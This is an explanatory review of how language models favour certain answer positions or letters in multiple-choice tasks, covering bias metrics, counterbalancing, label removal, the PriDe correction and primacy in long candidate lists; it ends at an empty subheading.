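# Primacy and center biases in language models' choice of answer position

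## What a preference for an answer position is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, deal with multiple-choice questions in two ways. Developers give them such questions to test what they know, and teachers and test-makers ask them to write new ones. In both jobs many models lean towards certain places in the list of options, whatever the options happen to be. Take an easy question:

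Which planet is closest to the Sun?

- A. Venus
- B. Mercury
- C. Mars
- D. Earth

Mercury's answer position is second in the list, and its option label is the letter B. Position and label go together in almost every exam, but they can be separated. If the same four options were lettered C, A, D, B, Mercury would still be second, but its label would be A. A model has a position preference if it tends to choose the second option however the options are lettered, and a label bias if it tends to choose the option labeled B wherever it appears in the list. Some papers call label bias "token bias", a token being the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. Selection bias is the combined effect of position preference and label bias on which option the model chooses.

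In an answering task, the model receives a question with its options and picks one. Researchers can let it write out its choice, or, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, they can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the highest. A direct answer is a choice the model gives without writing out any reasoning first. In a writing task, the model receives only a topic or a passage and composes the question, the correct option and the wrong ones, so it also decides where the correct one goes. Any position is acceptable in a single question, so a preference shows only over hundreds of questions.

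Models also differ in how far their training has gone. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow the planet question with another quiz question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning further trains the model to follow requests, using example answers, human or automatic preferences, or rewards. Models that one developer releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemini, form a model family and usually share much of their training data and methods.

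### Three shapes and the scores that summarise them

Suppose a model writes N questions with K options each, and the correct option is at position i in fᵢ of them. The share for that position is pᵢ = fᵢ/N. If the model has no preference, every share should be near 1/K, which is 25% for four options. Primacy bias is a surplus of correct options at the first position, and recency bias is a surplus at the last. Center bias, which requires at least three options, is a surplus at the middle positions over both ends. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) uses "primacy bias" for a Llama model that favours A in the questions it writes and "center bias" for a Gemini model that favours B and C.

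Three common scores boil the shares down to one number. The simplest is the summed deviation from uniform:

D = Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

D is 0 when the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, and with four options it reaches 1.5 when they are all in the same position. Half of D is the fraction of questions whose correct answer would have to move to make the spread even. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) apply half of D to the average probabilities a model assigns, while Tang and colleagues apply the full D to counts. A value of 0.40 in one paper is therefore not comparable with 0.40 in the other.

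The relative standard deviation of the position shares squares the deviations, so one large surplus weighs more than several small ones:

R = √( (1/K) Σ (pᵢ − 1/K)² ) ÷ (1/K)

Its maximum for four options is about 1.73.

The chi-square test asks a different question, namely whether chance alone could plausibly produce counts this uneven. With E = N/K as the expected count at each position,

χ² = Σ (fᵢ − E)² / E

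For four options, chi-square would exceed about 16.3 less than once in a thousand tries if the true spread were even. Because χ² = N × R², it grows with the number of questions, N, even when the preference stays the same. A large chi-square is therefore evidence that a preference exists, but a poor guide to how strong it is.

Two hypothetical models each write 480 questions with four answer positions. The first model's correct answers fall in those positions 192, 144, 96 and 48 times, decreasing steadily from first to last. The second model's counts are 72, 168, 168 and 72, highest in the two middle positions. The table adds a third model, which has the first model's counts in reverse order.

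| | Primacy | Center | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 192 / 144 / 96 / 48 | 72 / 168 / 168 / 72 | 48 / 96 / 144 / 192 |
| Shares | 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.40 |
| Summed deviation D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Relative deviation R | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Chi-square | 96 | 76.8 | 96 |
| First share minus 1/K | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Middle shares minus end shares | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |

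The summed deviation is 0.40 for all three shapes. Chi-square is 96 for the slope and 76.8 for the hump, but it can't identify the shape, because the reversed slope also gives 96. All three scores stay the same however the positions are reordered, because they measure only how uneven the counts are. A paper that reports only a bias score therefore doesn't show whether its model favours the first option, the last or the middle.

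Two differences distinguish these patterns. The first is the share of the first option minus 1/K, which is positive for primacy. The second is the combined share of the two middle options minus that of the two ends, which is 0.40 for the hump and exactly 0 for either slope. Both are needed because a low first share fits center bias and recency bias equally well. With five options there are three middle positions and two ends, so the second difference should use averages instead of sums.

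### When the questions have a correct answer

Counting works for the writing task because the model places every correct answer. In an answering task, someone else has already placed them, so a count of the model's choices reflects both its preference and the layout of the test. Suppose an exam has 480 questions, and the correct answer is first in 192 of them, second in 144, third in 96 and fourth in 48. A model that answers every question correctly will choose the positions in exactly those numbers, so its choices will match the primacy slope in the table even though it has no preference for any position.

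Real tests can have uneven answer keys. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, has its correct answers spread fairly evenly overall, from 22.9% at the first position to 26.9% at the fourth. But *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the social science part, 31.1% of correct answers are at the fourth position and 21.7% at the first. A test-taker who answered every question in that part correctly would therefore seem to have a slight preference for the fourth position.

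One way out is to pick questions so that each position holds the correct answer equally often. Another is to work with recall. The recall of a position is the share of questions answered correctly among those whose correct answer stands there. Writing rᵢ for the recall of position i and r̄ for the average, Zheng and colleagues measure selection bias by the standard deviation of recalls:

RStd = √( (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

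A model that answers every question correctly has a recall of 100% at every position and a score of zero, however the correct answers are distributed. But the measure relies on the correct answers being randomly placed, as Zheng and colleagues state. If the questions with the answer at D were harder, recall at D would drop even without a position preference.

Moving the answer takes care of this. The researcher shows every question K times, with the correct option at each position in turn, so that each position faces the same questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, do so for all of MMLU and report the gap between the best and the worst accuracy:

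Δ = max accuracy − min accuracy

Say a model scores 80% when every correct answer is first, then 70%, 66% and 64% as the answer moves down the list. The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy is 16 points, and the standard deviation of recalls is about 6.2 points. The effect can be large in practice, as when Zheng and colleagues raised one early Llama model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2% by putting every correct answer first. The gap uses only the two most extreme accuracies, and because it can't be negative, noise tends to make it look slightly larger than it is. Like the scores for counts, it also doesn't show which positions have higher accuracy, but readers can see this when a paper prints all four accuracies.

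Averaging accuracy over the placements instead measures how much the model knows, apart from its position preference. A model that ignores content and picks the first option 60% of the time, the second 20% and the others 10% each will score 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% as the correct answer moves through the four positions. Those scores add up to 100% and average 25%, the same as guessing, so anything above that average must come from content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) uses this average on 400 legal questions to test whether models can find the right answer from the options alone. For one of the models, Nova Pro, the four accuracies summed to 1.085 and averaged 0.271, which is not distinguishable from chance, although the model did have a position preference.

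Every measure of position preference based on accuracy also depends on how many answers the model knows. Suppose a model always picks the first option when it doesn't know the answer. If it knows half the answers, its accuracy is 100% when the correct option is first and 50% when it is anywhere else, a gap of 50 points. If it knows 90%, the gap is 10 points, because the model guesses less often, even though its habit is the same. A small gap in a strong model on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost its preference.

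A slight lean in a model's average probabilities can produce a large bias in its answers. Reif and Schwartz give the example of a model that assigns on average 55% to one answer and 45% to the other. If the same answer gets the 55% every time, the model gives that answer to every question. They therefore report both the halved deviation of the average probabilities and a relative standard deviation, which is the spread of the accuracies for the different correct answers divided by the overall accuracy. In their tests of Llama 2, instruction tuning improved the relative standard deviation but often worsened the halved deviation.

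The names of these measures are easy to confuse. RStd in Zheng and colleagues is the standard deviation of recalls, in percentage points, and it requires an answering task. Tang and colleagues use the same name and cite the same source, but their formula is R above, the relative deviation of position shares. They could not use recalls, because a model that writes its own questions has no recall to measure. RSD, the relative standard deviation of Reif and Schwartz, also divides by an average, but an average of accuracies. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, gives the formulas for RStd and RSD next to each other, with RStd defined on recalls. An RStd of 0.5 from Tang and colleagues and one of 5 from Zheng and colleagues are different quantities, and neither can be converted into the other.

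### The model that always picks the first of two

Many tests of language models have no correct answer that could be moved from one position to another. Instead, the model chooses which of two texts is better, or which of two outcomes it would rather bring about. The usual remedy for position bias in these tests is counterbalancing, which means showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for example, presents every sampled pair in both orders and counts a reply with no usable choice as half a vote for each option.

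When options are counterbalanced, a model that always picks the first one chooses X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first. Averaged over both orders, X wins 50% of the time, the same result as for a model that compared X with Y and had no preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare such a model to a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers to be fair will record that student as perfectly balanced.

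They found this in real data. Their test consisted of 18 workplace and value dilemmas in Korean, such as consistency against mercy, each with two options and no rule that settles the matter. Nine models from five companies answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the options one way round and 20 times the other. For each dilemma, let P be the share of answers that favour one designated side. The usual summary is an index of how firmly a model commits:

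extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

This measure is 1 if the model always takes the same side and 0 if it splits evenly. Won and colleagues also use the position-lock fraction, which is the share of dilemmas on which the model's most frequent answer letter is the same in both orders. A model that follows the content must change its letter when the options swap.

The three models whose preferences looked weakest on the extremity index also had the most locked dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an extremity of 0.06 and was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.34 and was locked on 11, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.48 and was locked on 9. The other six models scored between 0.77 and 0.95, with at most four locked dilemmas each. On one dilemma, Opus answered B in all 20 tries in each order, which gave a P of exactly 0.50.

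The correlation between the two numbers across the nine models is −0.986, but the paper points out that this is mostly arithmetic. A locked dilemma has P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so more locks must mean a lower index. The lock fraction also has a floor well above zero, because a model that flips a fair coin 20 times in each order will get the same majority letter in both about 34% of the time, or on roughly 6 of 18 dilemmas. The results for DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above that floor, but Sonnet's 9 locked dilemmas are not, so Won and colleagues leave Sonnet undecided.

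Better evidence comes from asking the same models again under other conditions. Won and colleagues first questioned the models through ordinary client programs. When they queried Opus directly through its API, its lock fraction fell from 0.61 to 0.39 and its extremity rose from 0.34 to 0.66. With reasoning switched on, the lock fraction fell further, to 0.22, while extremity barely changed, at 0.64. DeepSeek, whose client had left it almost no room to reason, went from fully locked to a lock fraction of 0.22, and its extremity rose from 0.06 to 0.63. The models' apparent neutrality was therefore a result of how they were asked. Won and colleagues conclude that the earlier figures did not measure the models' values, but they don't claim that the later figures are the true values. The study is small, with 18 home-made dilemmas and a convenience sample of models, and the switch from client to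 direct access changed more than one thing at a time.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view of the same behaviour. It interprets always answering A as the way a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. On this reading, the 50–50 average over both orders is the right answer. The paper supports this by showing that its models of preference fit the data much better when they average over both orders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds some support, as it found that in choices between options with different returns and risks, position mattered mainly when the two options were close in value.

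Both can be right about different cases. A position habit that only breaks ties will show up only on close pairs, and averaging handles it correctly. A habit that covers all 18 dilemmas, then mostly gives way to firm choices once the model can reason, is hard to explain as 18 ties. The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Won and colleagues want every such index reported with the lock fraction, compared with its chance floor, and recomputed for the dilemmas that are not locked. For Opus, the recomputed index was 0.62, against 0.17 on the locked dilemmas.

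A preference for one position can distort a comparison even if it decides only some of the pairs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines tests of whether models favour text written by models, and separates the pairs a model decides the same way in both orders from those it decides by order alone. About 42% of all pairs were decided by order alone. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the pairs containing its own product descriptions this way, against 26% of the others. This lowered the win rate of its own texts from 0.83 to 0.63 and made the model look as if it disliked its own writing. On the pairs it decided by content, this apparent dislike almost disappeared.

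In an ordinary two-option question, the lock fraction can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because it only measures how often a model repeats a letter. DeepSeek answered B 95% of the time, which could reflect a preference for the letter B or for the second and last option.

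## Telling a preference for a letter from a preference for a place

Like DeepSeek's long run of Bs, the results of most multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model prefers a letter or a position. Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, with 250 correct answers at each of the four positions, and recorded the choices of two 2023 models. The early Llama model llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo chose A 22.5% of the time, B 25.6%, C 32.3% and D 19.6%. These results could reflect primacy bias in llama-30B and a preference for the third position in gpt-3.5-turbo, or preferences for the letters A and C.

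Moving the correct answer through the list doesn't show whether a model prefers a letter or a place if the labels stay in alphabetical order, as they do in the tests of Li and colleagues. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoid D in a similar test, but cautions that this design cannot separate the letter from the position.

### Changing one thing at a time

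*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) changed the letters and the positions separately. It asked each question twice and counted how often the model switched to a different option. One test reversed the letters but left the options in place. Another reversed the options and kept each one's letter attached to it. A third reversed the options under fixed letters, as ordinary counterbalancing does.

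The results are clearest on Winogrande, a benchmark in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options. The table shows how often two sizes of Llama 2 switched, with size measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

| Change | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Letters swap, options stay | 4.3% | 88.7% |
| Options swap and keep their letters | 96.6% | 3.8% |
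| Options swap under fixed letters | 100% | 99.6% |

The smaller model almost always chose the same position regardless of its letter, while the larger one almost always chose the same letter regardless of its position. Both got fewer than half of the questions right, so content hardly affected either model's choices. Under ordinary counterbalancing (last row), the two models look alike despite their different biases.

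Zheng and colleagues used two other tests. In the first, they shuffled the labels, so that the options might be lettered B, D, A, C from top to bottom, and compared recall across the four letters. The recalls even out if the model favours the first option, because each letter appears there equally often, but stay uneven if it favours the letter A. In the second test, they removed the labels and asked the model to choose an option by its content. Any unevenness that remains must come from position, because there are no letters to prefer.

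For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of recalls was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it was 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. Both tests suggest that the model's lean towards C was mostly a preference for the letter. Using other symbols didn't remove the bias, as the standard deviation on MMLU was 3.8 with the numbers 1 to 4 and 8.1 with capital letters in brackets. Shuffling the labels also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 67.2% to 63.9%, because a list lettered B, D, A, C is odd to read.

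Across 20 models, removing the labels lowered the standard deviation by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias is a primary cause of selection bias. They think position preference also exists, but that it is irregular and depends on the model and the task.

Several models don't fit the main conclusion. Removing the labels raised llama-2-13B's bias score from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC, and raised llama-2-70B's from 4.1 to 4.9 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 3.0 on ARC. On CommonsenseQA, the score fell for both models. Zheng and colleagues suspect that letter and position preferences can offset each other. For example, a model that favors both the letter A and the last position may appear fairly balanced until the labels are removed.

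Other models kept most of their bias on MMLU without the letters. The score fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 for llama-30B, from 8.2 to 6.0 for vicuna-v1.3-33B and from 6.7 to 6.1 for falcon-40B. The two models whose choices opened this section therefore probably had different kinds of bias, since gpt-3.5-turbo's preference for C nearly disappeared when the letters were removed, while much of llama-30B's unevenness remained.

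### What label removal also changes

Removing the labels from an answering task also changes how the model answers. With labels, Zheng and colleagues took the letter with the highest probability under each open model. Without labels, they calculated the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length, and took the option with the highest result. They couldn't see gpt-3.5-turbo's probabilities, so they had it write out its chosen option in full. The drop from 5.5 to 1.0 could come from hiding the letters or from no longer having the model answer with a letter.

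Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, separated these two changes in 13 recent open models. They marked the options with either letters or identical dashes, and asked for either a letter or the full text of the answer. Their questions were strings of random words with an arbitrary "correct" option, so a model should score about 25%. But when they moved the correct answer to a new position, they also moved it in the five solved examples in the prompt. When the options had letters and the models answered with letters, every model averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%.

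Asking models to answer with an option's full text reduced the bias more than replacing the letters with dashes did. With full-text answers, six of the 13 models averaged close to 25% when the letters were shown, and eight did when dashes replaced them. Much of the benefit of removing labels therefore seems to come from not having to answer with a letter. This fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation of label bias, which is that the model assigns extra probability to certain letters when it has to produce one.

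The random-word test, though, mainly shows how readily models copy a pattern from examples, which is different from a preference they already have. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is a better test of existing preferences because Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer only in the test question. Using dashes and full-text answers lowered the variance of accuracy in nine of the 13 models but raised it in the other four, tripling it for Qwen3-14B. As in the older experiments, removing labels helped most models and made some worse.

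### Two results that give position more weight

Wei and colleagues' main results seem to contradict the conclusion about letters. They tested PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks, and in every combination except PaLM 2 on Winogrande, the models switched options more often when the order changed than when the letters did. GPT-3.5 switched on 31.0% of MMLU questions when the order changed and on 24.2% when the letters changed. The two larger Llama 2 models switched more often when the letters changed in 9 of 12 cases, mostly by small margins.

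Part of the disagreement comes from what the two papers measure. Suppose reversing the options changes a model's choice on 30 questions out of 100, moving it nearer the top on 15 and nearer the bottom on the other 15. Wei and colleagues would record a rate of 30%, but the recalls could stay even because the changes cancel out. A model's choices can therefore change often with the order without favouring any position. The two groups also used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different prompts, so the difference in measures may not explain the whole disagreement.

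Long lists provide stronger evidence of a preference for position. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models up to 160 numbered candidates and found that their choices shifted towards the start as the list grew. To check whether the small numbers on early candidates explained this shift, the researchers reversed the numbering so that the first candidate had the largest number. The choices were still concentrated at the start of the list in tasks involving question answering, medical diagnosis and the classification of scientific papers.

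A preference for small numbers would have moved the choices to the end of the list when the numbering was reversed, and a preference for large numbers would have put them there under the original numbering. Neither happened, so the order of the candidates must be the main cause. This doesn't refute the finding about gpt-3.5-turbo, which chose among four letters, but a result about letters in short lists can't be carried over to long ones.

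### Separating a prior from a belief

Zheng and colleagues also developed a correction called PriDe. It treats the probability of each label as the product of two quantities. The prior is how much the model favours a label before considering what the option says, and the belief is how much it favours the option's content. For any one order of the options,

P(label) = prior(label) × belief(option with that label) ÷ Z

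where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(label) = log prior(label) + log belief(option with that label) − log Z

The next step is to rotate the options under fixed labels until each option has had each label once, which takes four orders for four options. Over those four orders, A has met every option, and so have B, C and D. The average of the log beliefs is therefore the same for every label, and so is the average of log Z. Only the prior still differs between labels:

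average of log P(label) = log prior(label) + constant

A label's prior is therefore the geometric mean of its probabilities over the orders, rescaled so that the labels' priors add up to 1. Dividing the model's original probabilities by these priors and rescaling again gives the belief, which can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

Take a question with two options, X and Y. When X is at A, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. When Y is at A, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. It chooses A both times, and so contradicts itself. The geometric means are

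- A: √(0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.693
- B: √(0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.283

and after rescaling, the prior is about 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. In the first order, dividing by the prior gives 0.8 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.13 for X and 0.2 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 0.69 for Y. Rescaled, the belief in X is about 0.62. The second order gives the same number, so the corrected model chooses X both times. Simply averaging X's two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.4, would give 0.60.

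Running every question in four orders takes four times as much computation. PriDe avoids most of the extra computation by estimating the prior on a small sample of questions and using the average for the rest. With a sample of 5%, it adds 15%. On MMLU, this lowered the standard deviation of recalls for gpt-3.5-turbo from 5.5 to 2.8, compared with 1.1 when every question ran in all four orders. The correction mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. It doesn't always help, and for llama-2-70B the standard deviation rose from 4.1 to 5.7.

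The derivation assumes that the model's belief in an option doesn't depend on where the option appears, and that its prior for a label doesn't depend on which option has that label. The version that uses less compute also assumes that the prior carries over from one question to the next. Zheng and colleagues found some support for this last assumption, since each model's bias was moderately similar across subjects.

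Even if all of this holds, the prior still mixes letter and position. The options rotate but A always stays first, so the 0.71 in the example could come from the letter, the position or both. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but it doesn't matter for a correction, which should remove both distortions. To tell them apart, one could repeat the procedure with the first option labeled B and the second labeled A. The letter would be responsible if the prior for A were still 0.71, and the position would be responsible if it dropped to 0.29.

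### Removing labels when the model writes the question

In the writing task, models place correct answers closer to the front when the labels are removed. Tang and colleagues asked ten models to write questions on five school subjects. In one condition the options had the usual labels, and in the other the models wrote four unlabeled options and gave the correct answer as text. The researchers used a logistic regression that allowed for differences between models and between questions to estimate how the labels affect the chance that the correct answer comes first.

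Without labels, the odds of a correct answer in first place were 1.76 times as high as with labels (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 1.87). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 76% rise in the odds is a smaller rise in the share. Across the ten models, the average share of correct answers in first place rose from 27.9% with labels to 39.4% without them.

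| Model | First place, with labels | First place, without labels | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.1% | 41.2% | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 56.8% | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.1% | 57.9% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 1.49 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% | 2.96 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 29.3% | 42.2% | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 17.0% | 22.9% | 1.45 |
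| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% | 2.03 |

The increase is statistically significant in nine of the ten models. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which put 48.5% of its correct answers third when it had no labels.

After the shift, seven of the nine models put more than 25% of their correct answers first, and Qwen3 30B Instruct went from a deficit to a large surplus. DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 3 Pro still put fewer than 25% there, so they avoided the first position less than before but did not favour it. Tang and colleagues describe the shift as a stronger preference for the first position, which is misleading for these two models.

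### Why the effects differ

Some of the conflict between the two tasks comes from using different measures. The standard deviation of recalls rises with unevenness at any position, while the regression tracks only the first position. A model can therefore choose the first position more often while its recalls become more even overall. In reading-comprehension and image questions, Tang and colleagues found that answers shifted consistently towards the first position, but the change in the summed deviation varied between models. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that removing labels makes models more biased in general.

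Labels also have different functions in the two tasks. In an answering task, the model gives a letter as its answer, so a habit of producing C more readily than D affects the result. That habit can't affect the result if the model answers with the option's text instead. In a writing task with labels, the model writes A, B, C and D once each in every question, so it can't produce C more often than D, and the letter can only influence which option the model writes after it. Without letters, the options still follow one another, so a position preference can have as much effect as before.

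This explains why a position preference can survive in the writing task, but not why it should become stronger. Tang and colleagues suggest that labels act as positional cues that help the model spread the correct answers. Another possibility is that the most natural text to follow a question is its answer, so the model puts the answer first in a plain list, while letters make the list resemble an exam, in which the answer is often further down. Or the models may be biased toward both the letters B and C and the first position, so that when the letters are removed, nothing offsets the bias toward the first position. Zheng and colleagues suspect the same kind of counteraction in Llama 2. All three explanations predict the shift that Tang and colleagues observed, and their experiment doesn't show which is right.

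Shuffling the labels would also help, since a label bias would move the correct answer along with its letter, while a position preference would leave it in place. Tang and colleagues removed the labels but didn't shuffle them, so it remains unclear how much Gemini 3 Pro's preference for B and C depends on the letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 48.5% in third place without labels shows that at least its preference for the third position doesn't depend on the letter C.

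## The preference for the first option

*Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) was an early report of primacy bias in gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that preferred the letter C in four-option tests. The researchers gave the model a short text and a long numbered list of labels, and asked which label fitted. In one task, the text was a bank customer's message, such as "I need a new PIN", and the labels were possible requests. The researchers shuffled the labels before every question, so a model that chose by content alone would have picked each position about equally often, but gpt-3.5-turbo picked early positions more often. On TACRED, a task of choosing the relation between two people or organisations from 42 options, shuffling the labels a second time changed the model's answer on 87.9% of the test items. Because the first label was always numbered 1, a preference for small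 numbers could also explain why the model favoured early positions.

Some small open models choose the first option largely regardless of its content. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) tested 26 such models on 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories and stereotypes. They asked whether each statement was true, with the options A for yes, B for no, C for unsure and D for preferring not to answer. Thirteen models answered mostly or only A, although yes was correct for only about 5% of the statements. When the researchers shuffled the options, 11 of the 13 still answered A, whatever it now stood for.

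This preference could be primacy bias or label bias, and Khatun and Brown point out that "A" is also a common English word. Many of the models could hardly do the task. In 17 of the 26, the four letters had a combined probability of practically zero as the first token of the reply. Three models based on Mistral 7B, an open model from Mistral AI, gave much the same answers regardless of the order of the options.

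### Longer lists

The reversed-numbering test in *Overwhelmed by Choice* gives better evidence that position matters, and its longest lists show how large the effect can get. Lin and colleagues had models pick the right diagnosis from 160 candidates, using hospital records from the MIMIC database. The correct answers were spread evenly over the list, so a model with no position bias should have picked from each fifth about 20% of the time.

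| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

Longer lists make the questions harder, so the shift towards the front in those lists doesn't show that length itself strengthens the preference for early candidates. Phi-4-mini got 85% of the MIMIC questions right with five candidates but only 9% with 160, which left far more answers that the preference could affect. A constant tendency to pick an early candidate when the model can't identify the right one could therefore produce much of the shift.

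Lin and colleagues ran two further experiments on the advantage of early candidates. In the first, they kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved only the correct one. Llama 3.1 8B found the correct candidate less often the later it came, and the drop was steeper in longer lists. In the second, they noted which wrong candidate a model preferred when the correct one was missing, then inserted the correct one at different positions. The model usually switched to the correct candidate if it came early, but did so less often if it came later. Some of the stronger models improved slightly again when the correct candidate was at the very end.

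The amount of text doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Adding as many as 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, but no candidates, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by at most 8.5 percentage points on MIMIC and raised it slightly on HotpotQA, a task of finding the passages that answer a question.

The number of candidates also does not predict the size of the effect from one task to another. In tests by Wang and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo changed its answer after a shuffle on only 32.8% of items in MASSIVE, a collection of voice assistant requests with 60 labels. It did so far more often on TACRED, which has 42 labels. Their score for how unevenly the model's choices were spread over the list was 57.9% on TACRED and 18.8% on the bank messages, which have 77 labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to TACRED's difficulty, since models of that time were poor at identifying relations.

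It is still unclear whether the strongest recent models also favour the front of a long list. Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the diagnosis task, where its accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. They report only accuracy, which could fall this way even if the model had no preference for any position.

Order can also matter when earlier choices determine it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had populations of simulated listeners choose from 48 song titles, read the lyrics and recommend songs to later listeners. All the listeners in a population ran on the same model. When the list showed recommendation counts, putting the most recommended songs first moved the results further from the listeners' independent choices than random order did, for 12 of 13 models.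 But the prompt also told the models that the list was in order of popularity, so they may have followed the ranking as advice instead of favouring the top of the list.

### A mild excess over ten places

Primacy is much weaker in a test with ten options and no correct answer. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas about work, family, education and similar subjects. Each dilemma came with ten pieces of advice, each reflecting the values of a different cultural region without naming it. They rotated the order so that each region's advice appeared at every position equally often. If position made no difference, each region's advice would be listed first in 10% of the cases where a model chose it.

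The first position had the largest excess for nine of the ten regions. Its highest shares were 15.6% for advice in the style of Confucian Asia and 15.5% for Eastern Europe. Rahman and Salam call the position effects negligible because a standard measure of effect size stays below 0.10 for every region. This slightly understates the effects, since the models chose the Eastern European advice about 2.4 times as often at the first position as at the eighth (6.4%). The effect size for this region also implies a chi-square of about 144, whereas with ten positions chance alone would produce a value above 28 less than once in a thousand tries. The 17 models answered the same dilemmas, so their choices are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

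The exception was Nordic-style advice, which was every model's favourite, with 20.2% of all choices on average, and depended least on position. Its share was 11.4% at the first position and 12.7% at the fourth. Eastern European advice, the least popular with 5.6%, depended on position most. This is what one would expect if position mattered mainly when the models had no clear favourite. The position figures pool all 17 models, though, so a strong primacy bias in a few of them might not show.

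### One disagreement in ten wordings

Even within one model, the primacy effect can be several times larger with one wording than with another. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) tested Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. The model read two short documents that recommended different things, such as the project management methods Agile and Waterfall, and then had to answer which one to use. The options were the recommendations themselves, without letter labels, so a preference for a particular letter could not affect the answer.

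A preference for the word "Agile" could still look like a preference for a position. To remove it, Fitch ran every pair of words in four versions, exchanging both the order of the documents and the word that each document recommended. Let e be the logarithm of the odds that the model answers Waterfall and not Agile. The position effect is then

(average e with Waterfall second − average e with Waterfall first) ÷ 2

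A liking for either word raises or lowers both averages equally and cancels out. A negative result means primacy.

The result was negative in all ten wordings, ranging from −0.172 to −0.884, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If the model were otherwise undecided, it would choose the first document's word over the other 54% of the time in the weakest case and 71% in the strongest. The primacy effect was strongest when the documents had neutral headings and their sentences were identical except for the recommended word. It was weakest when one document was headed as an official guideline and the other as a team update, and their sentences also differed.

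Making the documents easier to tell apart often reduced the effect. With neutral headings, rewording one of the documents lowered it from 0.884 to 0.635. With identical sentences, the official and team headings lowered it to 0.569. But the headings had no clear effect in a version where both documents repeated a phrase of the form "is Agile" or "is Waterfall". Fitch also acknowledges that the reworded results are averages over two ways of assigning the sentences, which could make the effect look smaller.

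Position also mattered less than the source. When both the heading and the sentence marked one document as official and the other as a recent update, the source moved the answer by 1.054 and position moved it by 0.265. The study covers only one model, Gemma 4-e4b, and 13 word pairs from project management. Its results support a consistent direction for the model's primacy bias in this task, but no single figure for its strength.

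### When the options are nearly equal

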